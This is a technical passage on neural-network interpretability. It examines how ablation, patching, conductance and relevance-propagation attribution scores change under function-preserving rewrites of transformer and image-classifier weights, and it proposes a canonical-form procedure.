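We can show this with the two-block network without normalisers from the section on constants. On a stream (p, q), block 1 writes (0, ReLU(p)) and block 2 writes (ReLU(p + q), 0), and the reading vector is (1, 1). The rewrite adds c = (0, 3) to block 1's write, gives block 2's neuron a bias of −3, and subtracts c from block 2's write.

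Two equally common prompts have starting vectors (4, −6) and (1, 0). Block 1 writes (0, 4) and (0, 1) before the move, and (0, 7) and (0, 4) after it. The margin on the first prompt is 4 in both networks. The table gives block 1's scores on that prompt. Each score is the original margin minus the margin after the replacement.

| Method | Replacement before | Score before | Replacement after | Score after |
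|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 6 | (0, 0) | 9 |
| Mean ablation | (0, 2.5) | 3 | (0, 5.5) | 3 |
| Resample ablation | (0, 4) or (0, 1) | 2.5 | (0, 7) or (0, 4) | 2.5 |
| Patching from the second prompt | (0, 1) | 5 | (0, 4) | 5 |

Under mean ablation, for example, the stream between the blocks is (4, −3.5) in the original network. Block 2 adds (0.5, 0), so the final stream is (4.5, −3.5) and the margin is 1. In the rewritten network, the stream between the blocks is (4, −0.5) and block 2 adds (0.5, −3), which gives the same final stream and margin.

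In general, inserting a vector v into the rewritten network has the same effect as inserting A⁻¹(v − c) into the original. The mean write in the rewritten network is the old mean plus c, so subtracting c recovers the old mean. The same is true of a write taken from another prompt. But zero ablation inserts zero in both networks, and inserting zero into the rewritten network has the same effect as inserting (0, −3) into the original, which block 1 never writes.

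We can give block 1 almost any zero-ablation score by moving other constants. With c = (0, −4), the block writes zero on the first prompt, so deleting its write has no effect and the score is 0. With c = (0, −6), the score is −4. Gradient times activation also changes, from 8 in the original network to 14 after the move of (0, 3). Both methods give the same scores after a pure change of coordinates, because A maps zero to zero.

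A normaliser generally prevents constants from moving between successive blocks, but in real transformers they can still move between parallel blocks, as in Pythia, and between an attention head and its block's output bias.

This adds a reason to prefer mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both zero and mean ablation when searching for the parts of a model that a task needs. It found zero ablation too aggressive because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. The paper attributes this to the spoofing effect described in the first section. Zero ablation may also delete a constant that another component could supply equally well.

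Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method of replacing an activation with the least damaging constant, also gives the same answer after a rewrite. Every possible replacement in the original network has a counterpart in the rewritten one that does the same damage, so the minimum is the same. Adding random noise, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists among the alternatives, is sensitive to rescaling but not to moving a constant, the reverse of zero ablation. If a rewrite doubles an activation, noise of a fixed size disturbs it half as much.

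These results depend on A and c being the same on every input. *FPTQuant*'s transform does not meet this condition because it multiplies each write by a factor that varies from token to token. The average of the rescaled writes does not correspond to the average of the original ones, so mean ablation can give a different score even though the model's output is unchanged.

The later weights must also compensate for every activation that an intervention can produce, including those that ordinary prompts never produce. High-bias absorption can be exact on ordinary prompts and still fail this condition, because ablating an earlier block may lower a neuron's input below the constant we moved.

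### Activation patching when a computation has moved

Activation patching survives every change of coordinates and constants, as long as the replacement comes from the same network.

The result is different when a rewrite moves a real computation. In the example from the previous section, block 1 writes (0, ReLU(p)) and block 2 writes (ReLU(q − p), p). The rewrite moves the copying of p from block 2 to block 1, so block 1 writes (0, ReLU(p) + p) and block 2 writes (ReLU(q − 2p), 0). The margin is 8 on the starting vector (2, 1) and −1 on (−3, 1). The table shows the effect of replacing each block's write on the first input with its write on the second.

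| Network | Patched block | Write on (2, 1) | Replacement from (−3, 1) | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Block 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Original | Block 2 | (1, 2) | (4, −3) | 2 |
| Rewritten | Block 1 | (0, 4) | (0, −3) | 8 |
| Rewritten | Block 2 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | −3 |

Block 1's score rises from 3 to 8, and block 2's changes sign, even though the function hasn't changed. Both sets of scores are correct, because patching predicts what happens when we interfere with a particular block, and that differs between the two networks. A method that gave both networks the same scores would be wrong about this experiment in at least one of them. The changed scores would be misleading only if we presented them as facts about the function.

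*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a requirement called slice invariance, which makes a similar distinction. A "slice" divides the network into the part that computes an internal representation and the part that turns it into the output. A neuron must get the same score in two slices if it computes the same function of the input in both and the output depends on it in the same way. Moving the copying step changes what both blocks compute, so slice invariance applied to blocks would not require their scores to match.

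Observing the network on many prompts cannot replace intervening on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) considers the case where the observed activations never vary along some direction. We can then add a term to the later computation that is zero on every observed activation but changes along that direction. The observations stay the same, but an intervention that moves the activation in that direction can have any attribution.

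### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run of the network for every component, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If ã is the activation on the other prompt and δ = ã − a, the estimated change in the margin is g · δ.

The error in attribution patching's estimate does not depend on coordinates or constants. Let h(t) be the margin when we insert a + tδ. Patching measures h(1) − h(0), and attribution patching estimates it by the initial slope h′(0). The rewrite turns a + tδ into a′ + tδ′, with δ′ = Aδ, so h is the same function in both networks, and the true effect, the estimate and the error are unchanged. In the ablation example, patching block 1 changes the margin by −5 and attribution patching estimates −6, both before and after the constant moves.

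Moving a computation changes h, which changes the error. In the copying example, the estimated change for block 1 is −4 in the original network, and the true change is −3. In the rewritten network, the estimate is −14 and the true change is −8.

The error also depends on whether we measure an activation function at its input or its output. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input falls from 1 to −3, and the margin rises by 1 per unit of the neuron's output. Patching either the input or the output lowers the margin by 1. But attribution patching predicts a fall of 4 from the input and 1 from the output, because the ReLU's output stops falling once its input reaches 0.

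Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation. The first term equals ½h″(0), so it is also the same after a change of coordinates. They compute it with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. For large differences between prompts, they divide the path into several steps and correct each one. They also give an upper limit on the remainder, which uses the length of δ and a bound on how fast H can change. That limit can depend on the coordinates even though the error does not.

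In their measurements, most of the error arose downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse. This fits with what Baroni and colleagues found, that making GPT-2's normaliser scales constant did not improve attribution patching.

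The next table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
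| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works well on some tasks but barely helps with factual recall. A single step can overshoot, as it did for Pythia. Errors of this size can change a ranking, so attribution patching can be stable under rewrites and still be wrong. For example, one attention head in GPT-2's fifth attention block had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it only to 12th.

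### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend integrated gradients to hidden neurons with a measure they call conductance. Let x̄ be a reference input, and let α run from 0 to 1 along the straight path from x̄ to x. The conductance of neuron y is

C(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x̄_i) ∫ (∂m/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα,

where i runs over the input coordinates. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this simplifies to

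C(y) = ∫ (∂m/∂y)(dy/dα) dα.

Conductance sums gradient times change in activation over many small steps from a baseline to the input. Adding a constant to an activation doesn't affect the sum, because only changes count, and a rescaling cancels between the two factors. Conductance also captures effects that a single gradient can miss. Suppose a network doubles its input and caps the result at 1. At an input of 1, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times activation. With a baseline of 0, the conductance of the doubled value is 1, because the sum includes the part of the path before the cap.

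The conductances of all the neurons in a complete hidden layer add up to m(x) − m(x̄), a property called completeness. This holds because, by the chain rule, the neurons' integrands sum to dm/dα. Every complete layer therefore has the same total conductance.

In a transformer, the whole residual stream at one depth is a complete layer. The original network from the ablation example shows this, with input (1, 0) and reference (0, 0):

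| Point in the stream | State | Conductance of first coordinate | Conductance of second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Between the blocks | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After block 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Conductance can rank the parts of a layer but not whole layers. Even the ranking within a layer requires units that a rewrite cannot mix. For example, rotating the residual stream by 45 degrees between the blocks changes the shares of its two coordinates from 2 and 2 to 0 and 4. A rewrite cannot mix ReLU neurons, because the coordinate changes that commute with ReLU only reorder and rescale them.

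A block's write is only part of a layer, because the skip connection carries the rest of the signal past the block. Conductance can therefore give different scores to different writes, but completeness no longer applies. In the example, the embedding scores 4 and each block scores 2, for a total of 8, but the margin rises by only 4. The total is too high because the embedding's score already includes the effect of what it causes the blocks to write.

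Experiments on image classifiers give conductance mixed support. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with the effect of removing filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern) and found a correlation of 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They argue that removing filters one at a time favours gradient times activation. Filter removal and gradient times activation also both use zero as the "off" value. New classifiers using five filters chosen using conductance averaged 68.85% accuracy, compared with 56.94% for gradient times activation. Shrikumar and colleagues instead switched neurons off by setting them to their activations on a black image, and found that conductance and gradient times difference predicted the effects about equally well.

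Leino and colleagues measure a neuron's internal influence by averaging its gradient over a set of inputs, without multiplying by the neuron's activation or by a change in it. Given their axioms for input features, they prove that only this measure satisfies both slice invariance and an axiom that gives a neuron that exactly reproduces an input feature the same score as that feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence scores don't add up to the output and can have the wrong sign. Leino and colleagues reply that the scores need not add up, because influence measures how sensitive the output is to each neuron, not how much of the output to credit to it.

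Slice invariance is a weaker requirement than stability under rewrites. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights halves its influence. This doesn't violate slice invariance, because the neuron now computes a different function of the input, twice the old one. In a gated MLP, a neuron's scale factor can be negative, so a rewrite can reverse the sign of its influence, while its conductance stays the same.

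## Why does relevance propagation give different answers for identical networks?

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs. The result can depend on how the network splits its function into layers, and the strength of that dependence is set by the division rule. Dividing in proportion to the inputs' contributions gives scores that are stable under most weight changes that preserve the network's function. Rules that favour positive contributions lack this stability, and even rotating the residual stream can change the scores they give to blocks.

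### The axiom and the chain rule

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires a method to give identical attributions to any two networks that agree on every input, a property it calls implementation invariance. Its reason is that attribution assigns credit for an output to the input features, and this definition doesn't mention how the network computes the output. Training can also reach either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on the random starting point, and the paper considers it undesirable for this to change the attributions.

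Gradients satisfy the axiom. If f depends on g through an intermediate quantity h, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂g = (∂f/∂h)(∂h/∂g), so the gradient with respect to the input is the same whatever h is. Integrated gradients satisfy it too, because they use only gradients of the whole function.

DeepLIFT and relevance propagation replace gradients with ratios of finite amounts, for which the chain rule fails in general. DeepLIFT also runs the network on a reference input, and gives each neuron a slope equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues write the failed rule with a single number h in between, but in that case the differences cancel and the rule holds. It fails when neurons combine several inputs, as in their own example:

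f(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The two networks differ only in which neuron has the bias of −1. If x_1 is at least 1, the inner expressions are equal, and if x_1 is less than 1, both outputs are zero. At (3, 1), both networks output 1.

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
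| DeepLIFT, reference (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In f, the output neuron's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1/2, which halves the two contributions, 3 and −1. In g, the output neuron has slope 1, but the first hidden neuron's input rises by 3 and its output by only 2, so its slope is 2/3. This reduces the contribution of 3 to 2 and leaves the −1 unchanged.

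### Two rules for dividing relevance

Suppose a neuron receives contributions z_1, z_2, … from its inputs, each an activation times a weight. The epsilon rule gives input j the fraction z_j / (z_1 + z_2 + … + b + ε) of the neuron's relevance, where b is the bias and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The positive rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones.

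Consider a network with two linear layers,

h = (2x_1 − x_2, x_2) and y = h_1 + h_2.

The terms in x_2 cancel, so y = 2x_1. At x = (1, 1), both hidden values are 1 and the output is 2. Both rules give each hidden neuron a relevance of 1. The positive rule then gives all of h_1's relevance to x_1, because x_2 contributes negatively to h_1, and all of h_2's relevance to x_2, so the input relevances are (1, 1). If we merge the layers into y = 2x_1, the same rule gives (2, 0).

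The epsilon rule keeps the negative term. The contributions to h_1 are 2 and −1, so x_1 gets 2 and x_2 gets −1. x_2 also gets 1 from h_2, so the scores are (2, 0), as in the merged form.

Merging removes a layer, but the scores also change if we keep both layers and alter only the weights. Let h′ = (2x_1, x_2), and let the weights from h′_1 and h′_2 to y be 1 and 0. Then h′ is the old hidden layer in different coordinates.

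| Rule | h = (2x_1 − x_2, x_2) | h′ = (2x_1, x_2) | Merged, y = 2x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gamma, with γ = 0.25 | (1.67, 0.33) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Epsilon | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing relevance among the inputs, which puts it between the other two rules. Every attention head has two consecutive linear maps, the value and output matrices, and we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the head's output. The positive and gamma rules can therefore give different answers for functionally identical transformers when applied to these matrices.

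The epsilon rule does better because it is close to a gradient method. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the rule equals or approximates gradient times input under certain conditions, and Sarpong and Commey list ReLU networks without biases as a case where the two are equal.

All the scores in the table add up to 2. Relevance propagation is meant to conserve relevance, so each layer's scores should sum to the output. Checking the sums cannot detect that equivalent networks get different scores, because a rule can conserve the total and still divide it differently in each network.

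### What a bias absorbs

A bias also contributes to a neuron's input, so the epsilon rule assigns it a share of the relevance. That share normally stays with the bias, and only the rest is passed further back. Moving a bias to another layer therefore changes the layer totals.

In f, the output neuron receives 3 and −1 from the hidden neurons and −1 from its bias. Each gets the same value as its relevance, so the hidden neurons' relevances sum to 2. In g, the output neuron has no bias, so the hidden neurons get 2 and −1, which sum to 1. The first hidden neuron then splits its 2 into 3 for x_1 and −1 for its own bias.

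| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Total for the hidden layer | 2 | 1 |
| Scores of the inputs | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Total absorbed by biases | −1 | −1 |

The input scores agree here because the bias keeps its share, but the hidden layer's total is twice as large in f as in g. If we instead divide the bias's share equally among the neuron's inputs, the input scores are (2.5, −1.5) in f and (2, −1) in g. Sundararajan and colleagues report that relevance propagation gives different answers for these two networks, but whether it does depends on how the chosen version treats biases.

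### Image classifiers with batch normalisation folded in

The main controlled experiment comes from Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They compared relevance scores before and after folding batch normalisation into neighbouring weights. Let μ and v be the mean and variance saved from training. If batch normalisation follows a linear layer with weights W and bias b, and has its own weight s and bias t, the folded layer has

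W_new = (s/√(v + ε)) W and b_new = (s/√(v + ε))(b − μ) + t.

Folding batch normalisation into the neuron that follows it can change the relevance scores. Suppose two inputs both equal 4. Batch normalisation subtracts 3 from the first and divides the second by 4, and a neuron adds the results, giving 1 + 1 = 2. A program that passes relevance unchanged through the normalisation step assigns 1 to each input. The folded neuron computes x_1 + x_2/4 − 3, so the epsilon rule assigns 4 to the first input, 1 to the second and −3 to the bias.

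DenseNet needs an extra step because a ReLU separates each batch normalisation from the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues swap the ReLU and the batch normalisation, replacing the ReLU with a function that has a different threshold. The ReLU returns zero wherever the normalised value is negative, so the new function must switch at the point z where the normalised value is zero. For a negative weight s, this means keeping x when x < z, but the paper prints x < −z. If the code contains the same error, the folded DenseNet is not exactly equivalent to the original.

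The researchers took pretrained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121, and up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They tested three methods:

- Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the positive rule.
- LRP-α2β1, which counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once in convolutional layers, and applies the epsilon rule in fully connected layers.
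- LRP-ε+, which applies the positive rule in convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in fully connected layers.

Their metrics covered five aspects of a heatmap. The table gives one metric each for two of these, faithfulness and localisation. The faithfulness metric is the average fall in the class score as one blurs regions of the image, starting with the most relevant. The localisation metric, relevance mass accuracy, is the fraction of relevance inside the box around the object. Higher is better for both metrics, and each cell gives the values before and after folding.

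| Model | Metric | Excitation Backprop | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Faithfulness | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| | Relevance mass | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | Faithfulness | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| | Relevance mass | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Faithfulness | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
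| | Relevance mass | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | Faithfulness | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| | Relevance mass | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

Folding usually helped, and it helped DenseNet most. On EfficientNet it lowered the faithfulness of LRP-α2β1 by almost a third, which the researchers take as a sign that this rule suits the model poorly. The direction of the effect can also depend on the data. For EfficientNet with Excitation Backprop, folding lowered relevance mass from 0.79 to 0.72 on ImageNet but raised it from 0.26 to 0.37 on Pascal VOC, where the photographs are less neatly centred and the researchers had fine-tuned the model.

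They also tested a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. On complex questions, the fraction of the highest-scoring pixels that lay on the relevant objects rose from 0.54 to 0.63 with relevance propagation and fell from 0.66 to 0.62 with Excitation Backprop. They left out gradients and integrated gradients because folding doesn't affect them.

If the folding is exact, any change in these scores comes from the attribution method. The averages may understate the change, since two very different heatmaps can have the same fraction of relevance inside a box. A higher score also doesn't prove that the folded network's explanation is correct. A classifier may use the background, and many ImageNet objects are in the centre of the picture, so almost any central blob of relevance scores well.

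The earlier *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) compared folding with skipping the normalisation step during the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, folding gave more contrast between object and background. On handwritten digits, it made little difference for convolutional networks. Fully connected networks with batch normalisation gave unusable heatmaps either way, highlighting the whole centre of the image. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye and expected a good one to mark the pixels a person would look at, which tests plausibility more than accuracy.

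Both studies score the input pixels of image networks, and neither measures how much relevance each layer receives. They are therefore only indirect evidence about how relevance is divided among the blocks of a transformer.

### How the method handles a transformer

Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers because these models multiply activations together and normalise them by a scale that depends on the input (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), several methods hold the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics fixed and send relevance back only through the values. AttnLRP (2024) also sends relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. Researchers still use its rules, for example in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation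 at Inference Time* (2026).

The choice affects how much relevance remains after the backward pass. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for vision transformers, reports that sending relevance only through the values kept 0.82 of the total, while AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax kept 0.29. AttnLRP's treatment still located objects better on one standard model.

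This approach must hold the normaliser's scale fixed, because otherwise gradient times input sums to zero at the normaliser, as it did for the final normaliser in the first section. Nishankar and colleagues warn that leaving a single normaliser out of the special rule sets a token's total relevance to exactly zero without raising an error. A normaliser can be missed because a popular model library defines variants of LayerNorm that bypass changes to the parent class. Their program therefore checks every normaliser and stops if it finds one without the rule. The fault would not be visible in the heatmaps, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point.

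In *HiLRP*, as in most versions of the method, biases keep their share of the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* omits the relevance of biases from its formulas for simplicity. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that total relevance is not conserved if the relevance of position embeddings is ignored. Ignoring it also makes the token scores arbitrary in a model like GPT-2, where constants can be moved freely between the token and position embeddings.

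No one appears to have published a test of relevance propagation on transformers with different weights but identical outputs. Pahde and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. The effect of the rewrites therefore has to be derived from the propagation rules.

### Rewriting a transformer under each rule

When ε is negligible, the epsilon rule gives an activation a the relevance a ⊙ g, where g is a gradient computed with the normaliser scales, the attention weights and each neuron's ratio of output to input held fixed. Block k's total relevance is then w_k · g, where w_k is what the block writes to the residual stream. This has the same form as gradient times activation, so rotating the stream leaves it unchanged, and adding a constant vector c to w_k adds c · g to the total.

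The positive rule, however, can assign different relevance after the stream is rotated. The network from the section on rotation has starting vector (1, 0), writes (0, 1) and (2, 0), and reading vector (1, 1). Rotating its stream by the matrix that sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) changes the final stream from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and the reading vector from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.4). The two coordinates then contribute −0.2 and 4.2 to the output instead of 3 and 1. The positive rule drops the −0.2 and assigns the whole output of 4 to the second coordinate. In that coordinate, the starting vector and the two writes have values 0.8, 0.6 and 1.6, and they divide the relevance in that proportion.

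| Relevance through the skip connections | Embedding | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, original weights | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Epsilon rule, rotated weights | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Positive rule, rotated weights | 1.07 | 0.80 | 2.13 |

Folding a LayerNorm has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the normalised vector is (1, −1), the gain is (3, 1) and the bias is (0, 2), and a neuron with weights (2, 5) and bias 1 receives 12. After folding, the neuron's weights are (6, 5) and its bias is 11, so the two inputs and the bias contribute 6, −5 and 11.

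Suppose the neuron's relevance is 12, and LayerNorm's gain and bias divide relevance proportionally. Before folding, the neuron's contributions are 6, 5 and 1. All three are positive, so both rules give the same result. The second coordinate's 5 then splits into −5 for the normalised value and 10 for LayerNorm's bias.

| Rule for the weight matrix | Normalised vector, before folding | Biases | Normalised vector, after folding | Biases |
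|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | (6, −5) | 11 | (6, −5) | 11 |
| Positive | (6, −5) | 11 | (4.24, 0) | 7.76 |

With the positive rule, the scores depend on whether the software folded the weights when it loaded the model. The gamma rule has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Nishankar and colleagues set γ to 0.25 because γ = 0, which gives the epsilon rule, produces noisy heatmaps. Relevance is conserved for every γ, so they argue that γ affects visual quality and not validity. But conservation doesn't prevent the changes in these tables.

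### Is the network's structure part of the explanation?

One can defend these methods by rejecting the axiom. Pahde and colleagues note that relevance propagation treats a network as a message-passing system, so the network's structure affects the result by design. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers.

Relevance propagation's dependence on implementation is easier to defend for layer scores than for input scores. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the axiom of implementation invariance by defining attribution as credit to input features, but a layer is an implementation detail. If a rewrite moves a computation to another block, the blocks' scores should change. When scores differ between two equivalent networks, a reasonable test is whether an experiment on the networks' parts or inputs would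 also give different results.

In the two-layer example, both rules score the hidden neurons (1, 1) in the first form and (2, 0) in the second. Setting the second hidden neuron to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1 in the first form and has no effect in the second, which supports the different scores. But the positive rule also gives the input x_2 half the credit in the first form, even though changing x_2 never changes the output of either network.

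Batch normalisation that directly follows a convolution also fails the test. Folding it into the convolution leaves every value after the next ReLU unchanged, so no experiment on those values could distinguish the two networks. The same is true of the rotated transformer, where each block outputs the same vector in new coordinates.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an extreme case in VGG19, an image classifier. The researchers gave the network a grid of several pictures and connected each classification head to only one of them. They inserted a linear layer with two extra neurons, one that summed the activations from all the disconnected pictures and one that computed the negative of that sum. The next layer gave both neurons the same weight, so they cancelled and the output did not change. The positive rule still moved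 nearly all the relevance to the disconnected pictures, which could not affect the output.

A defender could reply that the new network does compute those two sums, and deleting one of the neurons would change its output. This justifies giving the neurons large scores of opposite sign, as the epsilon rule does, and those scores cancel when they reach the pictures. The positive rule keeps only the positive score, so it misdescribes the new network's structure as well as its function.

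## How can a claim about a layer be made independent of the choice of weights?

There are two ways to protect a claim about a layer from function-preserving rewrites. One is to convert the weights to an agreed canonical form before measuring. The other is to report only quantities that no symmetry changes. A canonical form gives every measure a definite value, but some of those values depend on which form was chosen. Invariant quantities don't depend on that choice, but some questions about layers can't be answered with them.

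### A canonical form, step by step

Han and colleagues describe a "quotient space" in which each point represents a class of weight settings connected by symmetries. A canonical form picks one member of each class. Van Nierop points out that the shared coordinates of the residual stream already remove part of the redundancy. No one appears to have published a complete procedure for removing the rest, but the following steps cover the symmetries described so far.

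| Step | Freedom it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fold normalisation gains and biases into the readers | Splitting a factor or constant between a normaliser and its readers | Nothing |
| 2. In LayerNorm models, centre all writes and switch to RMSNorm | Adding multiples of the all-ones vector to a write | Nothing |
| 3. Subtract the average row from the unembedding | Adding one vector to every row | Which average to use |
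| 4. Merge constants, such as value biases into output biases | Splitting a constant between components | Which component receives it |
| 5. Choose coordinates inside each attention head | Changes of coordinates inside a head | Signs and ties |
| 6. Balance neuron scales | Rescaling of ReLU and gated neurons | Signs of gated neurons |
| 7. Order neurons and heads by size | Permutations | Ties |
| 8. Rotate the stream onto its principal components | Rotations of the stream | Signs and ties |

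Folding must come first because it changes the input weights that step 6 balances and can create the value biases that step 4 merges. Step 8 works only when every gain is 1. Steps 7 and 8 can run in either order if step 7 sorts by the lengths of weight vectors, which a rotation doesn't change.

Step 4 also sets key biases to zero in models without rotary encoding. In GPT-2, it moves the average position embedding into the token embeddings.

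Step 5 can use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the singular values. Applying it to a head's product W_O W_V gives a new output matrix U√Σ and a new value matrix √ΣVᵀ. The same method works for queries and keys unless the model uses rotary encoding, in which case each coordinate pair has only a scale and an angle to fix.

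Step 6 gives a neuron's input and output weights equal length. The ReLU neuron from the section on rescaling has input weights (3, 4) and output weights (0, 1), with lengths 5 and 1. Dividing the input weights by √5 and multiplying the output weights by √5 gives both a length of 2.24. GELU neurons have no free scale, so this step doesn't apply to them. In a gated MLP, the step balances the "up" and output weights, but their sign still has to be chosen. A simple rule is to make the dot product of the gate and up weights positive, since rotating the stream doesn't change that product.

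Step 8 needs a sample of stream states. Suppose these are (3, 1), (1, 3) and their negatives. The states vary most along (1, 1) and least along (1, −1), so the state (3, 1) becomes (2.83, 1.41) in coordinates along these two directions. A copy of the network rotated by 90 degrees would give the same numbers, except that either coordinate might have the opposite sign. A stream with 768 coordinates has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible sign combinations, so the procedure also needs a sign rule, such as making each coordinate's largest embedding entry positive.

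*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) describes the same remaining ambiguities in its canonical basis, which is computed from a transformer's token states. If two directions carry exactly the same amount of signal, any rotation within their plane is equally valid. If the amounts are nearly equal, a slightly different text sample can rotate the axes a long way. The sample has to include states from an agreed set of depths, since an ordinary transformer allows only one rotation for the whole network. Using the principal directions of the unembedding instead requires no text.

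Researchers already use shorter versions of this procedure on other kinds of network. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026) maps each network to one representative, removing changes of basis, permutations and sign flips, before extracting features from its weights. For ReLU networks, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) matches each network's neurons to those of a reference network, then scales every neuron's input weights to length 1. The scaling is exact, but the matching is approximate because the available algorithms don't always find the best match. For classifiers, the method also rescales the last layer, which can change the probabilities.

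### Why reproducible numbers can still be arbitrary

Balancing a neuron and scaling its input weights to length 1 are both reasonable rules, but they can rank blocks differently. For each neuron, let p be the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights, which rescaling can't change. The neuron's squared weights sum to 2p if it is balanced and to 1 + p² if its input weights have length 1.

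| | Values of p | Weight norm, balanced | Weight norm, unit input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 6 and 1 | 3.74 | 6.24 |
| Block B | 4 and 4 | 4.00 | 5.83 |

Block B has the larger norm in the balanced form, but block A does in the other form. Agreement among people who use the same form is therefore not evidence that the ranking reflects what the blocks do.

The problem also affects direct logit attribution when a constant can move between blocks. Suppose an attention block and an MLP run in parallel, as in Pythia, with reading vector (1, 1) and the common factor 1/ρ left out. Excluding output biases, attention writes (−2, 0) and the MLP writes (0, 1) on some prompt, and their averages over a set of reference prompts are (−4, 0) and (0, 2). The two output biases sum to (4, 2), and the function doesn't determine how to divide this sum between the blocks.

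| Location of the output biases | Attention's share | MLP's share | Attention's share minus its average | MLP's share minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each block | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| All in attention | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All in the MLP | −2 | 7 | 2 | −1 |

Each row could be a canonical form, and each adds up to the true margin of 5. The three networks give the same output on every input, and their blocks' writes vary in the same way from prompt to prompt, so choosing one row as the canonical form is a convention, not evidence that its allocation of credit is the true one.

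It also leaves the special equivalences in place. For example, if two heads have identical query–key products, we can still shift value–output weight between them. In a GPT-2 model without LayerNorm, two spare neurons per MLP would still let us move a linear computation between blocks.

Canonical forms make attributions reproducible. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, balancing the paired matrices before computing gradients led to the same choice of heads for both versions of the weights in all 66 single-layer tests and all 14 tests that pruned or removed heads across a whole model. But removing those heads could still damage accuracy, and the paper warns that an invariant score may not select useful components.

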